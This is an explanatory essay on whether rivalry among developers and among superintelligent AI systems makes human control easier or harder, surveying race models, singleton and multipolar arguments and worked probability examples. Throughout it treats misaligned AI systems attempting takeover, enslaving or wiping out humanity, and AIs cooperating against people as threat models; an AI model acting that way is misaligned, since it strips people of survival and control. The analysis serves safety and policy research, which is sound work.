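# Does competition among superintelligent AI systems make them harder or easier for humans to control?

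## What competition and control mean here

Several companies and governments are trying to build AI systems that would far exceed human abilities. If more than one succeeds, their systems could exist at the same time, with different owners and perhaps different goals. Researchers in AI safety, economics and philosophy disagree about whether that would leave people better or worse protected.

One intuition is that rivals restrain one another. States form alliances against an aggressor, and a firm that overcharges loses customers to its competitors, so an AI system that turned on people might meet resistance from the others. Naam (2026), a computer scientist and science fiction author, takes this view in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*. He contrasts a future in which safety comes from the impeccable design of one system with a "Plural" future in which it comes from checks and balances among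 many. His evidence is mostly historical. He argues that concentrated power contributed to some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

The opposite intuition is that people would be caught between AI systems they cannot influence. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay broadly sympathetic to a world of many AI systems, lists its dangers: wide access to AI-assisted biological and cyber weapons, a constant risk that one system will attempt a takeover, and "multipolar traps", in which each party follows its own interest and all end up worse off. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), which argues for designing AI with other actors in mind, concedes that decentralization alone guarantees nothing.

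Rivalry among great powers has kept some small countries independent, but it did not save Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria divided among themselves in stages from 1772 to 1795.

### The main terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter one, requiring that the AI substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. The stricter definition settles part of the argument in advance, because a system that outmatches humanity in production and war needs little from people. A system that is only far cleverer may still depend on them for electricity, hardware and repairs.

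Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match what the relevant humans want, so it depends on which humans are meant. A system that faithfully serves one government may be dangerous to the citizens of another. Several systems can therefore each be well aligned with their own developers and still conflict with one another.

In a multipolar world, several AI systems, or several groups with such systems, hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines the term more loosely, as any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. In practice, multipolarity is a spectrum, with a few national AI projects somewhere in the middle and a dense network of AI agents, people and institutions at the far end.

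The opposite of a multipolar world is a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. A singleton may also contain many different independent agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does.

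Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton can form by convergence, when all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. A self-enforcing moral code that spread everywhere could have the same effect. Counting AI systems therefore does not tell us whether the world is multipolar. Five systems that had merged their aims and acted together would amount to a singleton, even if different companies ran them in separate data centers.

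Bostrom sees a case for both a singleton and a world of independent powers. A singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. For example, it could prevent arms races or avoid paths of evolution that end in dystopia. Its great drawback is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, competitors may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and flourishing societies elsewhere offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no comparable protections. This is the most careful version of the first intuition, but the protections Bostrom lists were observed among human societies, where people could leave, fight or copy their neighbors, and it is less clear whether they carry over to a world run by machines.

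Human control means people's ability to correct, restrict or shut down AI systems and to decide what happens to themselves and their resources. This definition combines control over AI systems with control over what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two and defines control in the second sense, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A struggle between AI systems, for example, could wreck human plans even if no system were trying to rule anyone. Control also comes in degrees, and one group may have it while another has lost it.

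### Survival, welfare and control

The word "safe" is often used for three different outcomes: whether people survive, how well they live, and whether they remain in charge. Competition can improve some of these while making others worse.

Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, describes futures in which people survive but lack welfare, control or both. In the worst one, AI systems find humans useful for a time and keep them as slaves, so people have neither. In the best one, AI systems serve human civilization like "very kind gods", and people flourish but could hardly be said to control them. Economic models can also separate survival from welfare. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, finds reasons for a misaligned superintelligence to spare humanity in each of three settings, but human welfare is worse in each setting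 than in the one before.

Well-intentioned machines do not guarantee human survival either. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, that a long and fruitless war among many aligned superintelligences could leave humanity as a "civilian casualty". An argument that competition makes people safer therefore needs to specify which of the three outcomes it is about. Most optimistic arguments are about survival.

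### Two kinds of competition

Competition between developers is different from competition between AI systems. Developers compete before and while they build a system, and their rivalry affects how much they test, how soon they release, and how many systems the world ends up with. AI systems can compete only once they exist, and their rivalry affects whether they watch, fight, bargain with or join one another. A person could consistently welcome competition between AI systems while fearing competition between developers.

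The two are linked, however, because competition among developers affects whether a multipolar world emerges. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favor multipolar outcomes and expect that more projects to build advanced AI would make them more likely by shortening the gaps between the leader and the rest. Yet they hesitate to recommend more projects, because these would also make humanity less likely to resolve never to build power-seeking AI and make dangerous systems harder to detect and disable before their release. They conclude that adding projects may not improve human safety on balance. Wu also prefers many AIs to one and wants countries to develop their own systems, but warns that a vicious competition resembling an arms race would make domination by a single AI more likely.

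No publicly known superintelligence exists on which to test how competition affects control. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. Until it does, the evidence consists of mathematical models, analogies with states, firms and markets, and experiments on present AI systems. A model's conclusions follow from its assumptions, which may be false. Analogies assume that AI systems resemble human organizations in the relevant ways, and experiments on weaker systems may not predict the behavior of far stronger ones.

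### A worked example with five systems

Simple arithmetic shows why the two intuitions can both seem right. Suppose developers build five equally powerful superintelligent systems, each with an independent 0.7 probability of being aligned. People's safety then depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect them.

With a single system, the chance of safety is 0.7. With five systems, if one aligned system is enough, disaster requires all five to be misaligned. The probability of that is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.002, so the chance of safety is about 0.998. If a majority must be aligned, the chance of safety is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five systems are aligned: 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 0.84. If all five must be aligned, the chance is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 0.17.

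The second column of figures repeats the calculation for systems that are more likely to be misaligned than aligned.

| What it takes to keep humans safe | Each system aligned with probability 0.7 | Each system aligned with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five aligned | 0.998 | 0.83 |
| A majority of five aligned | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| All five aligned | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| One system only, and it is aligned | 0.7 | 0.3 |

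In both columns, five systems are better than one when a single aligned system is enough, and much worse when all of them must be aligned. Under majority rule, having more systems helps if each is more likely than not to be aligned, and hurts if it is not.

Which of these three requirements applies depends on physical and political circumstances. One aligned system might be enough if it could reliably expose or block what the others were planning. A majority might be necessary if the stronger side won any dispute. All five would have to be aligned if any one of them, acting alone, could do irreparable harm, for instance by releasing an engineered disease against which the others had no timely defense. The number needed therefore depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much easier it is to attack with a technology than to defend against it. Naam's optimism appears to depend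 on this balance too. In an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he said that to change his preference for plural AI, he would have to believe that a single AI model, acting alone, could pose "a material extinction risk".

The example also makes the strong assumption that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If all five systems instead share the same flaws, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways, then either all five are aligned or none is. The chance of safety is then 0.7 under all three rules, the same as with a single system.

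Partial overlap is more realistic, and it greatly weakens the most hopeful case, in which one aligned system is enough to prevent disaster. Suppose there is an even chance that the five systems succeed or fail together and an even chance that they are independent. The probability of disaster is then about 0.15, compared with 0.002 under full independence. Adding four systems therefore halves the original risk of 0.3 instead of nearly eliminating it.

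The effect reverses under the strictest rule, which requires all five systems to be aligned. If they are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of safety rises from 0.17 to 0.7, because there is only one thing to get right. So variety among AI systems helps when one good system can rescue people, but is harmful when one bad system can ruin them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly note that a more varied population might make it harder for one AI to disable all its rivals, but also harder to align them all with the same strategy.

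### Why some authors prefer several AIs to one

The reasoning behind this example comes from *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper which uses a large population and a lower rate of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new system has a ten percent chance of being aligned. A single dominant superintelligence would then give humanity a ten percent chance. In a large multipolar population, the law of large numbers makes it nearly certain that about ten percent of the systems will be aligned, and these would act as humanity's advocates. They think people would be more likely to survive in the multipolar world. They add that a "critical mass" of aligned systems might be enough for people to survive, and that even if most systems were misaligned, people might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

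The law of large numbers makes the mixture of aligned and misaligned systems predictable, but not necessarily good enough. With a hundred independent systems, each with a ten percent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is above 0.9999, while the chance of an aligned majority is practically nil. Compared with the ten percent chance from a single system, having many makes safety nearly certain if the critical mass of aligned systems is one or a few, but failure nearly certain if it is half. The draft gives no estimate of the critical mass and describes its judgment as tentative. It accepts that a one-time gamble on a single system could be safer if persistent conflict among the AIs were likely enough.

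Wu also prefers several AIs to one, but argues for this differently, by comparing the two arrangements in a worst, a best and an intermediate scenario. In the worst scenario, the ruling AIs do not care about people. A single AI could exterminate humanity at will. If there were several, one might block another's attempt because it expected its rival to gain more from human extinction, and people might recover some strength while the AIs were busy with each other. In the best scenario, all the AIs mean to help, but even a helpful AI can misread an instruction, for example by keeping people happy with drugs. Other AIs could then punish or correct it under rules agreed in advance. In the intermediate scenario, some AIs support people and others do not, so people can side with their supporters. They would never have that option with a single AI. Wu admits that this could end badly but holds that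 having a choice is still better than having none.

Wu concludes that several AIs are better for humanity overall because they lead to better outcomes than one in every scenario. This follows only if the number of AIs doesn't affect how likely each scenario is, and competition between developers could easily change that. If one unhurried developer would produce a system with a 0.7 chance of alignment, while five developers in a race would manage only 0.3 each, the right comparison is across the columns of the table. Five systems then still have a better chance of a good outcome if one aligned system is enough (0.83 against 0.7), but a much worse chance if a majority must be aligned (0.16 against 0.7). The worst scenario also gives little weight to the possibility that conflict between the AIs would kill people, and the best one relies on AIs cooperating to enforce rules, an ability they could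 equally use against humans.

The arithmetic doesn't determine its own inputs. How likely each system is to be aligned depends on how carefully its developer builds it, and on whether a race leaves time for care. How many aligned systems people need depends partly on whether the AIs check one another or join forces. If too few are aligned, people will need something to offer the rest, or a way to penalize them. Once AI systems do most of the work, people could also lose control of decisions without any attack. Every figure in the table assumes that the five systems remain comparable and that people survive whatever happens between them.

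## How races between developers reduce safety

Building an AI system carefully slows a developer down. Researchers who are testing a system for dangerous behavior are not making it more capable, and every month of testing gives a competitor another month to release first.

A developer without rivals would keep testing as long as the added safety was worth the delay. Rivals change this calculation in two ways. If the first developer to succeed takes most of the profit or power, a developer that delays even briefly can lose them to a rival. And if a system escapes control, everybody suffers the damage, including developers who were careful. Each developer therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the risk.

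Some of the physicists working on the first atomic bomb faced a similar problem in the Second World War. They feared that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, but they also feared that Germany would build one first. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) recounts how Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than run any risk of ending humanity. Compton later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million. Calculations put the risk slightly below that, and the project went ahead. Polborn calls this precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists had the right model. One early hydrogen bomb test, for example, released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated.

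### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, which much of the later work extends or disputes. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first and ends the race. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

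Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", the loss a team suffers when somebody else wins. Teams with an enmity of 0 do not care who wins, while for teams with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − d, since it has to make up the gap by cutting precautions. The second team then compares two options:

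- If it overtakes, its own AI works with a probability of almost s − d. Success is worth 1, so its expected payoff is about s − d.
- If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s. That is worth 1 − e to the second team, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

Holding back is at least as good as overtaking when s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

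With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team then has an expected payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader were more careful and chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from holding back. The leader would lose the race, and the chance of disaster would still be about 60%.

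The leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead, not on how capable the teams are. If both teams improve equally, the leader takes no more precautions than before. If the lead almost disappears, the leader takes almost no precautions. Doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 would each raise the leader's safety to 0.8. This is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between competitors, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

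### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They do this for teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. They thought the last case was close to the situation of AI research at the time, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

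The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every row of the table, more teams mean more danger. The reason is easiest to see when the teams have no information. A team that cuts its precautions slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning, and this gain is the same however many rivals it has. The harm from cutting precautions matters only if the team wins, which has a 1 in n chance of happening with n equal teams. As n grows, the expected harm falls, so each team has more reason to cut its precautions.

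However, adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When capabilities range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

The table also shows that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether it needs to take risks. A team has reason to take them if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. At the highest enmity, teams are never safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, but at lower levels they can be, as in the table.

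These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. In its model, a lead only improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and about 98% of the time if it is 20. Low values suit a technology that nobody yet knows how to build, where luck matters a great deal, while high values suit an improvement on something that already exists.

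Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that public information leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut their precautions sharply if they discover they are close. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is larger, so a race with public information is safer than one in which each state knows only its own capability. One of their historical examples is Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The warning against sharing information therefore applies mainly to highly decisive races, where small leads settle the outcome. This matters for policy because competitors can learn how close they are from inspections and public capability tests.

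The closest race is not always the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so catching up increases the danger. If they are very hostile and the gap is fairly small, the lagging state cuts corners to try to get ahead. It has less reason to gamble once it draws level, so catching up makes both states safer. Holding a rival slightly behind, for example through export controls, could therefore be more dangerous than either a large lead or a tie.

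### Whether more competitors increase the danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects the way they divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote a larger share of it to speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

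They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. Their explanation, published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, is that a disaster caused by a competitor would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. Given that the others are racing, Dziuda says, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each firm.

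Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI more or less dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, they may put some of the extra resources into safety, so limiting computing power could make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

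In his 2025 paper, Polborn, one of the three, had reached a different conclusion about the number of players. Each player in his model chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but if any player goes beyond an unknown threshold, everybody suffers a catastrophe. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a player that is more careful than the others lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. As a result, all players end up equally reckless. How reckless they are depends only on the player who most wants to win, because that player has the strongest reason to go further than the rest.

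In this model, having two developers is less safe than having one or having more than two. As the number of developers N grows beyond two, a small loosening of restrictions becomes less likely to change who wins. The benefit of loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The harm to each developer from a catastrophe hardly changes because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead", no matter how many others die.

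Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. With two labs, each devotes 11%; with three, 50%; and with four, 95%, the most the model allows.

The next table shows how risk changes with the number of competitors in three of these models. The figures for Armstrong and colleagues use the same assumptions as before, with everyone's capability known. The figures for Polborn assume that winning is worth half as much as avoiding a catastrophe, that a player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and that players settle on the safest level they can sustain.

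| Competitors | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan | Polborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 53% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 61% | 81% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 67% | 81% | 6.8% |

Only the direction of change is meaningful here, because the levels depend on illustrative inputs that nobody has measured. For example, Gan takes the 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the strength of competition to match it.

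The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner turns on its AI, so a team's corner-cutting does no harm unless it wins. The more rivals a team has, the less its own safety matters. In Polborn's model, every player ends up with a working product, and a player that goes further than the others always raises the risk, even if it loses. Adding players does not make that increase any smaller. Polborn's result also requires that even the keenest player would rather survive without the prize than take an even chance of winning or dying.

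The models also differ in their assumptions about resources. In Polborn's 2025 model, the only drawback of restraint is a loss of competitive strength, and a new player doesn't reduce the resources of existing ones. In the later model, firms pay for safety out of a limited budget, and more firms mean smaller budgets. The two papers therefore address different questions, so Polborn's work on both is not contradictory.

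The optimistic result about additional players also depends on Polborn's assumption that all players share the same unknown threshold, which makes five equally reckless players no more dangerous than one. If each system could instead go wrong independently, and the players behaved exactly as in the table, two systems with a 9.1% risk each would produce a disaster about 17% of the time, and five systems with a 6.8% risk each would do so about 30% of the time. Gan finds something similar when each lab carries its own fixed hazard. Individual labs may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

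Adding a third or fourth competitor could thus help safety if AI systems tend to share the same flaws, but is likely to hurt it if they fail independently or if the newcomers draw on the same pool of talent and chips. Going from one developer to two looks bad for safety in all of these models. Even in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where competing firms can restrain themselves, they push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

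### Safety gains that speed up the race

Competing developers may respond to cheaper or more effective safety measures by taking more risks, so these measures may not fix the neglect of safety that races may cause. Economists call this response risk compensation, and a common example is a driver who goes faster because the car has better brakes.

Stafford and colleagues find that risk compensation can weaken or even reverse the benefit of safety work on technologies so risky that no competitor is using them. Suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 50% chance. The powerful system is too dangerous, so the state uses the modest one. If researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 20%, a state that badly wants to win might switch to it, which would raise the actual risk of disaster from 5% to 20%.

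In Gan's calibrated model, faster racing cancels only part of the gain from better safety research. If safety research became a quarter more productive and labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would raise the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. A rule requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, would cut the risk to about 54%, even though the labs would use all the rest for capability research.

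Safety research is still worth doing during a race, even though developers use some of the added safety to move faster. It is most likely to increase risk when a system was once too dangerous for anyone to consider building, and the research makes it just safe enough to tempt a developer.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a terrible shared risk need not stop a race to AGI, although fear of mutual destruction is a common explanation of why nuclear powers have not attacked one another.

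In Tan's model, two players race to deploy an AGI worth V. Deploying costs I. The system is aligned with probability p, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, the expected payoffs are:

- for the player that deploys first, pV − (1 − p)D − I;
- for the follower, −(1 − p)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in the payoffs for leading and following, because the follower suffers just as much as the leader. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's cancels this term and leaves pV − I. A player therefore prefers to deploy first whenever V is greater than I/p, however large D is.

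Deploying is worthwhile in its own right only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V > (I + (1 − p)D)/p. When V is between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

For example, suppose the deployment cost is 10, the chance of alignment is one half, and the loss from a catastrophe is 100. Players will race if the AGI is worth more than 20, but deploying has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 120. If the AGI is worth 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so both would rather lead. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the leader would expect to lose 480 and the follower 500. Leading would still be better by 20, but the suicide region would widen from between 20 and 120 to between 20 and 1,020.

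Tan's algebra compares only leading with following, and leaves out the option in which neither player deploys yet. Nobody suffers the catastrophe in that case, so its cost does not cancel out of the comparison. The result therefore holds when a player is convinced that its rival is about to deploy regardless. Tan accepts this and presents the model as a description of a race already under way. He contrasts it with work by researchers at RAND, a US research organization, on the earlier choice of whether to accelerate. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first, though they think incentives currently favor acceleration.

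The cancellation also requires both players to be equally likely to cause a catastrophe. In Tan's model, a player that thinks its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's has a further reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D, the harm from a catastrophe, multiplied by the difference between the two chances of alignment. With chances of 60% and 40%, the premium is 20 when D is 100, and 200 when D is 1,000. The developers most afraid of AI may therefore race hardest, as long as they trust themselves more than their competitors. Tan sees this logic in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. By the same formula, a player that believes its rival is safer would have a reason to hold back, and that reason would grow with the size of the catastrophe. However, few developers seem likely to believe this about a competitor.

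Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that the prize for winning may be smaller than advocates of racing assume, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this to the United States and China. They warn that trying to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom in both safety practices and safety regulation, since governments can drop rules for the same reason that companies skip tests. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Tan's central assumption that a rival will deploy regardless does not yet apply to competition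 between these two states, although it may apply to competition between companies.

### When customers and liability reward safety

In most industries, competition does not make products steadily more dangerous. Airlines and carmakers compete hard, and a reputation for accidents is bad for business. AI companies can also lose customers or face court fines.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products with it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies using an AI chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Such accidents cost the agency money through lost reputation or penalties. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training.

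Competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, which help it take customers from its rivals. Each agency therefore wants to spend more on safety, but because its rivals lose the customers it gains, total profits would be higher with less of this spending. Tsoy's formulas suggest that if the products are moderately similar and accidents fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, each of two competing agencies would aim for roughly 15% more safety data than would maximize total profits, and each of five for roughly 50% more.

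Safety does not always rise with the number of firms, because more competition also lowers profits and gives each firm less reason to spend on anything, including safety. In Tsoy's model, the total safety investment behind each product can fall as the first few competitors enter. It rises again only when there are enough firms to make it worthwhile for the provider to do more of the safety work for all of them.

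The provider has weaker incentives to invest in safety than the travel agency does. Tsoy assumes that customers and courts blame the agency for an accident, not the company that trained the model. The provider gains from safety only through the fees it can charge, and bargaining gives it just part of the value it creates, so it may invest too little even by the industry's own standards. Market pressure for safety is therefore strongest on firms like the agency, which have the least influence over how the underlying model works. This seriously limits the optimistic case, because the developers racing toward superintelligence are in the provider's position.

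Tsoy restricts the analysis to errors less severe than catastrophes. Customers can punish a company for unsafe products only if accidents are frequent enough to notice, people can tell who caused them, and the company suffers more from them than its competitors do. Toxic language, bad advice and leaked data meet these conditions fairly well, but a loss of control over a superintelligent system would meet none of them. It might happen only once, without useful warning, and it would harm careful developers and their customers along with the careless one. A company could also have an excellent record with customers while neglecting tests for dangers that no customer has encountered.

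Liability could fill part of this gap by making a developer pay for harm to others. In Tan's two-player model, a private penalty of twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player would eliminate the suicide region. No company could pay such a sum, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect it. Tan replies that the threat can still deter a developer before it releases an uncertified system, because the developer cannot know whether a failure would be survivable and must consider that it might face a court afterward. That argument is more convincing for disasters that a company could plausibly survive and pay for. Beyond that point, a larger penalty adds little deterrence, because bankruptcy limits what the company can lose. Penalties for releasing an uncertified system avoid this problem, since a regulator can impose them before anything has gone wrong.

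## When competing developers slow down together

A regulator could slow every developer at once. Without one, a company that slows down has to hope that its competitors will follow. In most of the race models described so far, they are unlikely to, because each developer chooses once and cannot react to the others. Real companies watch each other for years and can change course at any time.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms that can react to each other would hold back without a government forcing them to. Their answer depends on how dangerous the race is, how fast safety work advances, and how quickly each firm can see what the other is doing.

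### A race in which firms can respond

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm that races for one period adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If the more capable firm goes above it, both firms face a chance of disaster in each period (the hazard rate), and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises the logarithm of its profit by a, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by b, where a is larger than b. The firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

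Pacing means advancing at speed g to stay exactly level with the threshold. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant h whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Suppose both firms are level with the threshold and slow from speed 1 to g for one period. Each firm ends up with 1 − g less capability than if it had raced, a loss of (1 − g)a. Its rival also has 1 − g less, which is a gain of (1 − g)b for the firm. Both also avoid one period of hazard, so joint pacing is at least as good for each firm as joint racing when h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

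If safety advances at half the maximum speed and a − b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05 per period. If a period is one year, this means roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year. Below this level, the firms would rather take the risk together than give up the growth.

A firm that is ahead can also reduce the danger by slowing down alone, since the danger depends only on the leading system. But its rival doesn't slow down, so nothing offsets the firm's loss of (1 − g)a. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.15.

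These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same numbers, with a discount rate of 0.2. Values are multiples of a firm's current profit per period.

| Hazard per period | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.7 | 8.3 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Only pacing |

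In the middle row, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a race can continue indefinitely because slowing down is a mistake if the rival is going to race anyway. When the firms are level, neither can reduce the danger alone, because if one slows, the other becomes the leader and the danger continues.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm starts level with the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. Racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to the firm. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 if the rival then keeps racing and, by the same formulas, about 0.370 if the rival slows down too. The firm therefore gains about five times as much if the rival slows down as it loses if the rival keeps racing, so it should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the rival will do the same. The parameters are illustrative,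 but they show that pessimism about the rival's response can be enough to keep a race going.

Firms can also back up restraint with a threat. Both pace until one races, and from then on both race. The threat is believable in the middle region because racing is a firm's best reply to a rival that races.

Waiting too long can rule out restraint even when the hazard is high enough for firms to choose it. Firms already far above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they stop growing but remain exposed to the existing danger. In the middle row of the table, both firms prefer pausing to racing only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 periods.

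Faster safety work makes pacing more attractive, since the firms give up less growth by matching its pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. This can be true alongside Gan's finding that developers use safety improvements to go faster, because the two models treat safety research differently. In this model, it raises the capability threshold below which there is no danger, while in Gan's it only makes each level of capability less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety work alone cannot eliminate the bad outcome. When the hazard grows in proportion to how far the leader is above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms' maximum speed.

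### Why hidden models make restraint harder

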